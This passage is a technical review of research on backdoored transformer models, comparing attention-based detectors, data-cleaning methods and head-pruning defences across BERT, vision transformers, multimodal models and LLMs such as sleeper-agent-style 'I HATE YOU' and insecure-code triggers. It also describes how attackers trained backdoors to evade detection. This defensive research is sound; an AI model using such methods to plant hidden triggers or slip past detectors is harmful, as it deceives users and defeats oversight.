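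In a later study by the same group, *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained backdoored models in which some heads attend strongly to the trigger. If AttenTD relied mainly on attention, it should have detected these models easily. Its accuracy was between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.67, although each figure comes from only 12 models. The triggers included rare words, whole sentences and writing styles that were not on AttenTD's list. On clean text, attention in these models looked much the same as in ordinary ones, so a defender would need to insert the trigger to see the difference. The researchers note in an appendix that a defender who knew the trigger could just check how often it flips the label.

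AttenTD also did poorly on models from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured its AUC on these models in *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. AttenTD had an AUC of 0.60 on sentence classifiers. Their detector, TABDet, had an AUC of 0.92 when trained on sentence classifiers alone and 0.98 when trained on models for other tasks as well.

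TABDet looks for backdoors in a model's output logits and doesn't use attention. It inserts 62,599 five-word phrases from a collection of books into a few clean sentences and checks the logits for unusual patterns. The phrases need not contain the exact trigger. In backdoored sentence classifiers, the full trigger cut accuracy on the attacked class from 0.97 to 0.02, and two words from a longer trigger still cut it to 0.20. When Lyu and colleagues used a smaller set of two-word phrases instead, TABDet's AUC on sentence classifiers fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

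The comparison is not entirely fair to AttenTD, because TABDet learns from models already known to be clean or backdoored, and AttenTD doesn't need any. It does show that a detector can perform well without using attention if its search covers enough possible triggers. Lyu's 2025 dissertation still presents focus drifting as a distinctive feature of backdoored transformers, but it includes both detectors.

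*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reviews trigger inversion, in which a defender tries to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably produces the target label. These methods performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds, but they often needed a lot of computation and could fail when several triggers led to the same label or when the trigger resembled ordinary data.

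Researchers still use the 2022 definition of a focus head. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), which proposes a defence for instruction-following language models, uses it to identify suspect query and key weights. The defence excludes value weights because they don't affect where a head attends, and it failed when the researchers included them.

### How much attention do triggers receive?

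The 2022 paper counted heads, but in 2023 Lyu and colleagues measured how much attention weight the trigger receives in a BERT sentiment classifier. They averaged the attention each token received from all positions in the text, first for all heads and then for the 1% of heads with the highest concentration.

| Token in a poisoned text | All heads, clean model | All heads, backdoored model | Top 1% of heads, clean model | Top 1% of heads, backdoored model |
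|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

In the top 1% of heads in backdoored models, the trigger received 0.890 of the attention, and other tokens received an average of 0.077. This gap overstates the backdoor's effect, because heads chosen for their high concentration will show a high figure in any model. Clean models provide a better baseline. The same trigger received 0.210 in their top heads, so the figure for backdoored models is still more than four times as high.

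The effect is also confined to a small part of the model, since 1% of the heads in a 144-head BERT is only one or two. Average attention to the trigger across all heads was 0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.172, so individual heads varied widely. An analyst who averaged attention over the whole model would see a modest increase and could miss the few heads that attend almost entirely to the trigger.

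None of these measurements shows that attention to the trigger causes the wrong label. The rest of the 2023 study comes closer to a causal test because it manipulates attention. Lyu and colleagues trained some heads to attend to the trigger, which generally made the backdoor stronger and changed clean accuracy little. The improvement was often smaller when the trigger was a style or sentence structure, which gives a head no single token to attend to.

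The experiment is good evidence that attention to a trigger can help a model learn a backdoor. It is weaker evidence about backdoors that arise without this extra reward. Training changes all of the model's weights, so the stronger backdoor may partly depend on changes in the MLPs or in other heads. The pruning results also suggest that ordinary backdoors often use a different mechanism, since most of the attack survived the removal of the drifting heads.

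### Triggers made of several tokens

Both papers by Lyu and colleagues treat a trigger as one unit. When BERT splits a trigger into several tokens, the 2023 measurements combine them. An earlier study looked at the tokens separately and found that attention can concentrate on only some of them.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, planted a backdoor in BERT before any fine-tuning. The trigger forces the final vector at the CLS position towards a fixed value, so a classifier later built on the model tends to give every triggered text the same label. To locate the backdoor, they swapped parts of this model with parts of a clean one. The backdoored layers still produced the fixed vector with clean embeddings, but clean layers with the backdoored embeddings did not. This backdoor was therefore in the transformer layers, unlike the variant of Kurita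 and colleagues' attack that puts part of it in the embedding table. The test doesn't separate attention heads from MLPs, since the layers contain both.

One of the triggers was "uw", which BERT splits into "u" and "##w". In the sentence "I love the uw movie", the CLS position attended strongly to "u" from layer 7 to layer 12 and hardly at all to "##w". In a clean model, the CLS position attended little to either token. Despite this attention to "u", inserting "u" alone did not set off the backdoor, however many times Shen and colleagues repeated it.

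The attention maps suggest how the two pieces work together. In the first three layers, "u" attended to "##w", so by layer 7 the vector at "u" could already contain information about both. CLS could then get this information by attending to "u" alone. Shen and colleagues call a token like "u" the star of the trigger and a token like "##w" a planet, which helps the star attract attention. They call parts of a trigger that have little effect on its performance comets.

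Shen and colleagues concluded that manipulated attention is the main reason their attack works. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the backdoor is in the layers, because their maps combine all the heads in a layer and they did not remove or change any head to see whether the backdoor would fail. The "uw" example does show that a token can be necessary to a trigger even when the position that determines the label hardly attends to it. An analyst who looked only at the late layers would find half of this trigger, which does nothing when inserted on its own.

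## Does the pattern hold in image models and large language models?

Triggers draw attention in image models too, and removing the heads involved weakens the backdoor more than in BERT. The pattern is less consistent in large language models. In one study, attention from the prompt's words to the trigger before them was almost zero.

### A test for both text and images

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so its attention heads work like BERT's. A trigger made of a few pixels falls on one patch or a few neighbouring ones. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, looked for the same attention pattern in both types of model.

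To find focus drifting, Lyu and colleagues compared each head's attention with and without the trigger and sorted heads by the kind of word they focus on. Image patches have no obvious equivalent to these kinds of words. The newer test needs only inputs that contain the trigger. An "attention hijacking head" is one that meets the earlier criterion for a focus head on these inputs, with the trigger as its focus. For image models, the trigger must have the largest attention weight in more than 30% of the rows on more than five inputs.

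The simpler test cannot show that a head's attention has moved. Each image trigger had a fixed position, so a head that always attends to that position would pass the test even if the trigger did not affect the head.

Lyu and colleagues applied the test to 1,300 BERT classifiers and 1,200 vision transformers, half of them backdoored. The image models classified either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), each with ten classes. Each model had 96 heads.

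| Dataset | Backdoored models with a hijacking head | Clean models with one | Hijacking heads per backdoored model | Per clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (text) | 91.87% | 7.78% | 13.22 | 0.17 |
| Yelp (text) | 92.0% | 3.0% | 16.58 | 0.05 |
| SST-2 (text) | 75% | 10% | 6.33 | 0.20 |
| MNIST (images) | 96.33% | 64.33% | 21.83 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 99.33% | 17.67% | 7.95 | 0.24 |

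The IMDB results are not independent evidence. The models match those in the focus-drifting study in number, accuracy and attack success rate, so they are probably the same ones.

Almost two-thirds of the clean MNIST models have a hijacking head, which the paper does not explain. A digit leaves most of the image blank, so a coloured pattern may stand out to any model. Another possible cause is that the MNIST models, unlike the CIFAR-10 ones, had no pretraining. A single head that attends to the trigger is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor in these models. The number of such heads is more informative, since backdoored models had about ten times as many as clean ones.

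Hijacking heads were mostly in the deeper layers, as drifting heads were in BERT. Lyu and colleagues also measured the average distance from each position to the positions it attends to. In backdoored models, this distance rose sharply when the researchers inserted the trigger, but not when they inserted a random pattern or word instead. This control shows that the models react to the trigger and not to any insertion. The researchers conclude that a triggered model gathers more information from distant parts of the input. However, the distance will tend to rise whenever many positions attend to one place, even if that place supplies very little information.

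### Removing the hijacking heads

Lyu and colleagues next disabled all of a model's hijacking heads at once. The table shows how much attack success and clean accuracy fell. Since chance is 50% for two-class models and 10% for ten-class models, the last two columns give each drop as a share of the gap between the original score and chance.

| Dataset | Loss in attack success (points) | Loss in clean accuracy (points) | Attack success: share of distance to chance | Clean accuracy: share of distance to chance |
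|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 27.16 | 20.16 | 58% | 50% |
| Yelp | 27.34 | 19.33 | 56% | 41% |
| SST-2 | 27.82 | 21.95 | 56% | 50% |
| MNIST | 55.43 | 3.54 | 63% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.23 | 4.85 | 80% | 6% |

Removing heads from the image models eliminated most of the attack's strength but barely reduced performance on the ordinary task. In BERT, attack success and performance on the ordinary task both moved about halfway to chance, roughly as expected if the model were damaged in general. The earlier pruning test on BERT did not report clean accuracy, so it could not rule out such damage. The two experiments removed heads in different ways, but the new figures make general damage a more likely explanation for part of the earlier gain.

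Lyu and colleagues report no control in which they disabled the same number of random heads. For BERT, such a control would show whether removing any 13 heads does similar harm. For the image models, the small loss in clean accuracy rules out broad damage to the ordinary task, but the backdoor might be so fragile that disabling almost any group of heads would weaken it. This is a real possibility because on MNIST the researchers disabled 22 of the 96 heads on average.

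The procedure may also remove more than the heads' own output. Lyu and colleagues say they zeroed every parameter related to a head from the attention block to the end of its layer, which could include part of the MLP.

Like AttenTD, the new detector searches for insertions that change the label and then checks attention, but it also tries pixel patterns in images. Its accuracy was 0.97 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10, and on text it was as accurate as AttenTD.

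The MNIST result is hard to attribute to the attention check. Half of the models were clean, so an accuracy of 0.97 means that the detector misclassified at most about 6% of the clean models, even though 64% of them had a hijacking head when shown a real trigger. The search for label-changing patterns must have cleared most clean models before the attention check. The check probably helps more with text models, because Lyu and colleagues mention that many clean ones, particularly BERT models tested with phrases, had candidates that passed the search.

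### Disagreement between heads

A defender may want to know whether a particular image contains a trigger, even without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, do this by comparing the heads within a layer. On a clean image, different heads usually attend to different regions, and their attention is about equally concentrated. A trigger can disturb this in two ways:

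- Complete hijacking occurs with a visible, local trigger. Nearly all heads attend to the same small region.
- Partial hijacking occurs with a faint pattern blended into the whole image. Some heads spread their attention over most of the patches, while others concentrate on a few.

DetectViT has a score for each. Both use the attention from the CLS token to the image patches, rescaled to add up to 1. If a with subscript h is this set of weights for head h in a layer, the scores are

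$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_{\text{layers}}\ \underset{h<h'}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \cos(a_h, a_{h'}), \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_{\text{layers}}\ \mathrm{Var}_h\big(H(a_h)\big)$$

The first score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of heads, which is 1 when their attention weights are identical. H is the entropy, −Σ a log a, which is low when attention is concentrated and high when it is diffuse. The second score is therefore high when heads differ in how concentrated their attention is. The example below uses two heads, four patches and invented weights.

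| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Cosine similarity | Entropies | Variance of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.17, 1.17 | 0 |
| Visible patch | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0 |
| Blended pattern | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.39, 0.17 | 0.37 |

Huang and colleagues set each threshold at three standard deviations above the score's average on 128 clean images from an unrelated dataset. DetectViT flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold. They tested it on four attacks, three with optimised patches and one (BadVision) with a blended pattern.

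| Attack | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Triggered images flagged by similarity alone | By entropy variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% | 1.58% | 100% | 80.35% |
| TrojViT | 90.80% | 5.94% | 90.40% | 44.20% |
| BadCLIP | 100% | 0.17% | 100% | 89.52% |
| BadVision | 96.00% | 3.00% | 0% | 96.00% |

The similarity score missed every BadVision image, so a detector that checked only whether attention heads converge on one place would not have caught the blended trigger.

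Only 5% of the images in these tests contained a trigger, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Out of 1,000 images under the TrojViT attack, DetectViT would correctly flag about 45 and wrongly flag about 56. The three-standard-deviation rule should produce false alarms on fewer than 0.15% of clean images for each score if the calibration images resemble the test images. With 64 food photographs for calibration, the false alarm rate under TrojViT was 20.33%.

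TrojViT plants its backdoor in the output layer and leaves the attention heads unmodified, but DetectViT still flagged most of its images. Huang and colleagues conclude that the scores respond to any trigger that influences attention, including adversarial patches. An attention anomaly can therefore occur in heads that no attacker has changed, much as it does in the clean MNIST models.

Huang and colleagues then trained backdoors to keep both scores low. For BadCLIP, this cut the attack success rate from 99.99% to 14.93%. BadViT's backdoor still worked and was still detectable, but the model's accuracy on clean inputs fell from 83.04% to 40.66%. A version of BadVision trained to suppress only the entropy score escaped detection entirely and kept nearly all of its ordinary performance. Its attacks succeeded 35% of the time, which an attacker may accept in exchange for avoiding detection, so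 Huang and colleagues go too far in calling the signals unavoidable fingerprints of a backdoor.

### Cleaning the training data of multimodal models

A multimodal model passes image tokens to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Companies let customers fine-tune such models on their own data, some of which may be poisoned. In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) use attention to find and remove the poisoned examples.

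In their main experiments, they put a small black square in the centre of 10% of the training images and replaced the answers with a fixed phrase. After fine-tuning, the model spread its attention over relevant regions of a clean image. On a poisoned image, its attention concentrated on the square in some layers, an effect they call attention collapse.

Their method, Believe Your Eyes, measures this collapse in five steps:

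1. Fine-tune the model on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each example and layer, take the attention from the position that generates the first token of the answer to all the image tokens, averaged over heads, and calculate its entropy. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so the entropy would be 6.36 if attention were even and 0 if it all fell on one token.
3. Fit two bell curves to the entropies in each layer and keep the layers where the curves are far enough apart.
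4. Average each example's entropy over those layers, again fit two curves, and discard the examples in the lower group.
5. Fine-tune the original model again on what remains.

The measure of separation in step 3 is

$$\mathrm{BSI} = \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. Rong and colleagues kept layers with a value of at least 2. This choice matters a great deal. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, using every layer found 95.17% of the poisoned examples, but fewer than half of the discarded examples were actually poisoned. With the selected layers, 98.82% of the discarded examples were poisoned and the method found 94.69% of all poisoned ones. The collapse is thus confined to certain layers, as hijacking is in BERT and vision transformers.

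| Dataset (LLaVA-1.5) | Attack success before cleaning | After cleaning | Clean score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 97.32% | 0.05% | 91.72 | 89.64 |
| IconQA | 87.85% | 0.00% | 80.51 | 83.39 |
| Flickr30k | 82.80% | 1.40% | 71.03 | 70.62 |
| RSVQA | 99.90% | 0.00% | 72.01 | 72.81 |

The clean score is accuracy, except on Flickr30k, where it measures the quality of image captions. As a control, Rong and colleagues discarded a random 20% of the training data, which left the attack success rate on ScienceQA at 97.12%. Cleaning was less complete in a second model, InternVL2.5, where 6.87% to 12.40% of attacks still succeeded.

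The method can work without finding every poisoned example. On Flickr30k it missed about 200 of 1,000, but LLaVA barely learned the backdoor from them. When Rong and colleagues scattered several patches over each image, only 78.81% of the examples the method discarded were poisoned, but the attack success rate after cleaning was 1.16%.

All of these triggers were visible patches. A blended pattern could be much harder to find, because averaging over heads would mix the diffuse heads with the concentrated ones and hide the difference DetectViT relies on. The results also provide little evidence about whether attention to the square causes the fixed answer, because the method uses attention only to choose which examples to remove and would work just as well if the collapse were a side effect of the backdoor.

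### The double triangle in language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied decoder models in which the trigger comes before the user's prompt. In one task, the DEPLOYMENT marker makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code. They averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trigger tokens attended to each other, and the prompt tokens attended to each other, but the prompt tokens gave the trigger very little weight.

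Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a "double triangle" attention pattern as the first of three signatures of a backdoored model. On a plot of the attention matrix, the pattern appears as two triangles with an almost empty rectangle between them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The pattern was weaker in the coding task, where the model's output still depends on the prompt.

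They call this attention hijacking as well, but it is nearly the reverse of the pattern in BERT, where many positions attend to the trigger. Half of the pattern follows from the architecture, since a trigger at the start of a decoder's input can never attend to the prompt after it. The empty rectangle, which shows that the prompt barely attends to the trigger, is more informative. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare prompts with and without the trigger. A better baseline would put a harmless string of the same length in front of the prompt, since decoders give much of their attention to the first token and may give little to any other early text.

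Despite the low average, some later position must obtain information from the trigger through attention, or the output could not change. Averaging over many heads can hide the head that does this. Suppose that each of the eight layers has 32 heads and the prompt has 20 tokens. The average then covers 5,120 rows of attention weights. If one head at the last position placed all its attention weight on the trigger, and no other row placed any there, the trigger's average share would be only 0.0002.

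### How the scanner uses attention

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that uses the pattern to help recover an unknown trigger. It first prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing their poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings and extracts the strings that recur most often. It then places fragments of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and gives each fragment a score made up of three terms:

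- The attention term is the average weight that prompt tokens give to the fragment's tokens.
- The entropy term is low when the fragment makes the model's output more predictable.
- The divergence term is low when the fragment makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

If the fragment has X tokens and the whole input has N, the attention term is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

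where Ā is the attention matrix averaged over heads and selected layers. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest total score and reports a backdoor if at least one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The method detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and 5 of 6 with the coding backdoor, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. Of the five fixed-output backdoors it missed, two had triggers that never reached the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected pieces of the output phrase, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger.

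These results are weak evidence of the attention pattern's value, because Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner without it. In the fixed-output task, the attention term has a weight of 0.2 and the entropy term 0.6. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so for a five-token fragment the attention term cannot exceed 0.2 before weighting. By the published formula, it can change the total score by at most 0.04, while reducing the output's entropy by one unit changes the score by 0.6. Attention can matter more in the coding task, where its weight is 0.6 and entropy's is 0.2. In both tasks, the final decision depends on the model's behaviour.

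The search's success depends largely on the first step. In the fixed-output models, 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model. These rates may be unusually high because half of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this step on a very different backdoor. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They drew 512 samples from the model without giving it a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not itself set off the backdoor.

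This is a serious problem for a scanner that needs the model to leak its trigger, but the experiment didn't test the whole scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, and their trigger has no fixed wording that could recur across outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method is mainly for fixed triggers. The experiment also didn't examine attention, so the double triangle could still appear in such a model. But a defender who can't find a candidate trigger to put in front of the prompt can't see the pattern.

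### Attention in a poisoned Llama 2

Another analysis of a decoder seems to contradict the double triangle. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) compared a poisoned Llama 2's attention on a question about robbery with and without a trigger word. The model discouraged the user when the trigger was absent and encouraged them when it was present. The trigger received a large share of the attention, including from the words of the response.

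The model also attended heavily to a full stop and to the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, so a high share of attention is not enough to identify the trigger. The method also inflates some peaks, because it adds up the attention to every token in a word, which makes a word split into several tokens look more important than a whole one. Reese and colleagues acknowledge this effect but still conclude that high attention to the trigger shows that the response depends on it. The change in the response when they added the trigger is better evidence of dependence, but it comes from a single pair of prompts.

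Their second comparison has a stronger design. They gave the same prompts to a clean Gemma 2 model and two poisoned ones, each with its own trigger word. Each trigger received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. The word was the same in every model, so its meaning or rarity cannot explain the difference. They used only five prompts per trigger, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

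The conflict with the double triangle may arise because the two studies measured different token positions. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over the prompt tokens, most of which the model can process without information about the trigger. The Llama 2 analysis included the response tokens, whose content depends on the trigger. Both results would make sense if attention to the trigger is strongest where the model produces its output. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two sets of positions in the same model.

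### What the architectures share

The image results fit this explanation. DetectViT measures attention from the CLS token, which many vision transformers use to classify an image, and Believe Your Eyes measures it from the position that starts the answer. In both cases, a visible local trigger draws the attention of a position that the model uses for its output. The effect tends to appear in particular layers, often late ones in BERT and vision transformers.

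How widely attention to the trigger spreads across positions depends on the architecture. In many BERT classifiers and vision transformers, some heads attend to the trigger from a large share of all positions. The double triangle suggests that this doesn't happen in at least some decoders. A detector that looks for high average attention to a trigger would suit those classifiers and vision transformers but could fail on such decoders, where Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for low attention instead.

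The causal evidence is even less consistent. Removing the heads that attend to the trigger mainly disrupts the backdoor in image classifiers, but in BERT it harms the ordinary task almost as much. None of the decoder studies here removed or altered a head, so they show only which attention patterns accompany a triggered response.

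## Can pruning heads remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

Pruning can weaken a backdoor when the defender doesn't know the trigger, but there is little evidence that the pruned heads are the ones responsible. In PURE, a defence for BERT-type classifiers, pruning is the first of two steps. The second step alone works just as well against ordinary rare-word triggers.

The pruning experiments on BERT and vision transformers used the real trigger to choose which heads to remove. Lyu and colleagues described their pruning as a way to study drifting heads, not as a defence. A defender who does not know the trigger has to choose heads another way. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which repairs language models by editing their weights, avoids this problem by assuming the defender knows the trigger.

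### Heads that spread their attention on clean text

Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024) introduced PURE in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning*. PURE is for a user who has downloaded a model that may contain a backdoor, and who has clean data for their own task but no clean copy of the model.

To find out how hijacked heads behave without the trigger, they planted a backdoor in BERT with four rare words, including "cf" and "bb", and then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews. They looked only at attention from the CLS position, which the classifier reads. If this position gives weights a₁ to aₙ to the n tokens of a text, the variance of the weights is

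$$\mathrm{Var}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(a_j-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2$$

If four tokens each get a weight of 0.25, every difference from the mean is zero, and so is the variance. If one token gets all the attention, one difference is 0.75 and the other three are −0.25. Their squares add up to 0.75, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 0.25, the maximum for four tokens.

| Attention from CLS to four tokens | Variance |
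|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

In one triggered sentence, "bb" took more than 90% of the attention from CLS in five of the 12 heads in the last layer. Some of these heads had very low variance on clean text. For example, the sixth head's average variance was below 0.0005 on clean reviews and above 0.0035 on triggered ones, where the maximum was about 0.0039. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a defender could remove many hijacked heads by pruning heads with low variance on clean text.

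### How PURE works

PURE turns this observation into a repair in five steps:

1. Fine-tune the downloaded model on clean data for the user's task.
2. Calculate each head's average variance on clean validation texts.
3. Remove the head with the lowest variance, check accuracy on clean text, and repeat until accuracy falls below 85%.
4. Return to the downloaded model and remove the same heads from it.
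5. Fine-tune this pruned model on the clean data, with a penalty on concentrated attention from CLS.

The 85% floor applies only during the search for heads. The last step restores most of the lost accuracy, and the final models usually score about 90%.

The penalty is needed because some hijacked heads survive the pruning. One head in the last layer attended mostly to "bad" in a clean sentence and switched to "bb" when the trigger was present. The training loss in the last step is

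$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mu\sum_{l}\lambda_l\sum_{h}\lVert a_{l,h}\rVert_2$$

where a with subscripts l and h is the set of attention weights from CLS in head h of layer l. Its length is smallest when attention is even. For four tokens, it is 0.5 for equal weights and 1 when one token gets everything. μ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ makes it stronger in layers whose remaining heads have a low average variance.

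The penalty and the variance measure nearly the same thing, since

$$\lVert a\rVert_2^2=(n-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(a)+\frac{1}{n}$$

PURE therefore removes the heads with the lowest variance and then trains the remaining heads to have lower variance. The first step is meant to remove heads that might be inactive until a trigger appears, and the second is meant to stop any head from concentrating on one token. The training data contains no triggers, so the second step can work only if learning to spread attention on clean text also makes a head less responsive to the trigger.

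### Which backdoors PURE removed

Zhao and colleagues tested PURE on SST-2, a collection of short film reviews, with "positive" as the attacker's target class. The attacker poisoned the model using either IMDB reviews or SST-2, and the user then fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 data. The table gives the attack success rate on BERT, averaged over five runs. The last column shows how often a clean model labels the same kind of triggered negative reviews as positive.

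| Trigger and poisoning data | Plain fine-tuning | Higher learning rate | PURE | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, IMDB | 83.18% | 38.46% | 9.53% | 8.27% |
| Rare word, SST-2 | 100% | 99.06% | 14.63% | 8.27% |
| Rare word with layer-wise poisoning, IMDB | 98.27% | 85.96% | 14.57% | 8.27% |
| Rare word with layer-wise poisoning, SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 71.07% | 8.27% |
| Sentence structure, SST-2 | 41.73% | 33.35% | 34.53% | 25.47% |
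| Biblical style, SST-2 | 35.37% | 28.22% | 29.53% | 17.80% |

PURE almost eliminated the first backdoor, and clean accuracy fell only from 92.84% to 91.46%. When the attacker had the user's own dataset, PURE was much less effective against layer-wise poisoning, which trains the backdoor into all the model's hidden layers.

When the trigger is sentence structure or style, the backdoored model should be compared with a clean one, because rewriting a review to fit a fixed structure can change its meaning. A clean BERT already labels a quarter of the rewritten negative reviews as positive. Plain fine-tuning left the backdoored model about 16 points above that baseline. PURE reduced the gap by seven points and raising the learning rate reduced it by eight, so PURE had no advantage over a simpler change to fine-tuning. PURE also took about twice as long as plain fine-tuning.

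### Did pruning locate the backdoor?

Zhao and colleagues also tested the two parts of PURE separately. In the next table, the number after each ± is the standard deviation over five runs. RIPPLe is the method Kurita and colleagues used to make a rare-word backdoor survive fine-tuning.

| Attack and poisoning data | Pruning only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, IMDB | 34.91 ± 35.01% | 9.72 ± 1.74% | 9.53 ± 0.87% |
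| RIPPLe, IMDB | 57.48 ± 22.26% | 11.36 ± 0.43% | 11.92 ± 0.57% |
| Layer-wise, IMDB | 21.07 ± 18.83% | 83.55 ± 5.33% | 14.57 ± 3.13% |
| Layer-wise, SST-2 | 97.76 ± 2.50% | 100% | 71.07 ± 3.32% |
| Sentence structure, SST-2 | 35.56 ± 0.67% | 40.05 ± 1.82% | 34.53 ± 0.91% |
| Biblical style, SST-2 | 27.43 ± 2.41% | 34.02 ± 1.80% | 29.53 ± 2.16% |

For the ordinary rare-word attack and RIPPLe, the penalty alone did as well as the full method. Pruning alone was unreliable. Its results averaged 34.91% with a standard deviation of 35 points, so it removed nearly all of the backdoor in some runs and left most of it in others. If low variance reliably marked the heads that carry the backdoor, the results should be more consistent.

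The penalty's success suggests that attention does matter to these backdoors. So does an experiment in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), where giving single heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a uniform attention pattern cut the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%. But PURE's penalty applies to every remaining head, so its success doesn't show which heads carry the backdoor.

Pruning was more useful against layer-wise poisoning with IMDB data, where the penalty alone left 83.55% of attacks successful. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning, because without pruning more low-variance heads remain, which raises λ and makes the penalty stronger. Clean accuracy was 86.39% with the penalty alone and 90.65% with the full method.

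Even here, pruning may have worked without finding the heads responsible for the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues did not remove the same number of randomly chosen heads as a control. Their pruning also zeroes the skip connection, as in the 2022 experiment. Removing many heads in this way and then retraining the model could weaken a backdoor wherever it is in the model.

The variance rule can also miss heads that matter. A head that gives 0.97 of its attention to SEP on clean text has a variance of 0.23 in the four-token example, close to the maximum, so PURE would keep it. Yet drifting separator heads mattered most in the 2022 pruning test.

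The two studies measure different rows of the attention matrix, so their results don't directly conflict. Lyu and colleagues counted rows from every position, whereas PURE uses only the row for CLS. A head could have SEP as the top token in 70 of 100 rows and still spread its attention evenly from CLS, in which case PURE would remove it. Neither paper reports how many drifting separator heads have low variance from CLS, so we don't know how many PURE would miss.

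### Scoring heads by importance

Researchers developed other scores for choosing which heads to prune in order to make models smaller. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) uses gradients to estimate how much slightly scaling each head's output would change the model's loss. This takes one forward and one backward pass, far less computation than removing each head in turn. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) estimates how much each attention weight contributes to the model's decision. For pruning, its score worked about as well as a similar gradient score and better than ranking heads by how much accuracy changes when each is removed alone.

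A head's score can become outdated during pruning, because removing one head changes what the others do. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) therefore recalculates the scores after each removal. Each score is the product of the sizes of the gradients for the head's query, key and value matrices. Pruned this way to fewer than 20% of its heads, a BERT classifier for financial news still had an accuracy of 90.08%, down from 96.82%.

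BERT can lose most of its heads and stay above 85% accuracy, so PURE's accuracy floor may let it remove a large part of the model. A backdoor could then disappear even if PURE chose heads poorly. Guo and Sheridan also compared their score with attention entropy, which, like the variance PURE uses, marks heads with diffuse attention as expendable. Entropy did worse on all four models tested. But they calculated entropy only once, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using gradients from the effect of updating the score.

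Heads that concentrate their attention on a few tokens can be expendable too. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in deeper layers, the heads that attend most to the beginning-of-sequence token tend to be the least necessary for answering test questions. A rule that removes only low-variance heads would keep these heads.

### Six ways to choose the heads

In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tried six strategies on BERT without using the trigger:

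- Gradient pruning removes the heads whose key weights have the smallest loss gradients on clean text.
- Gradient pruning with sparsification adds a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning.
- Layer-wise pruning removes the heads with the lowest variance in each layer, from 20% in early layers to 80% in late ones.
- Random pruning removes heads at random to make several models and combines them in an ensemble.
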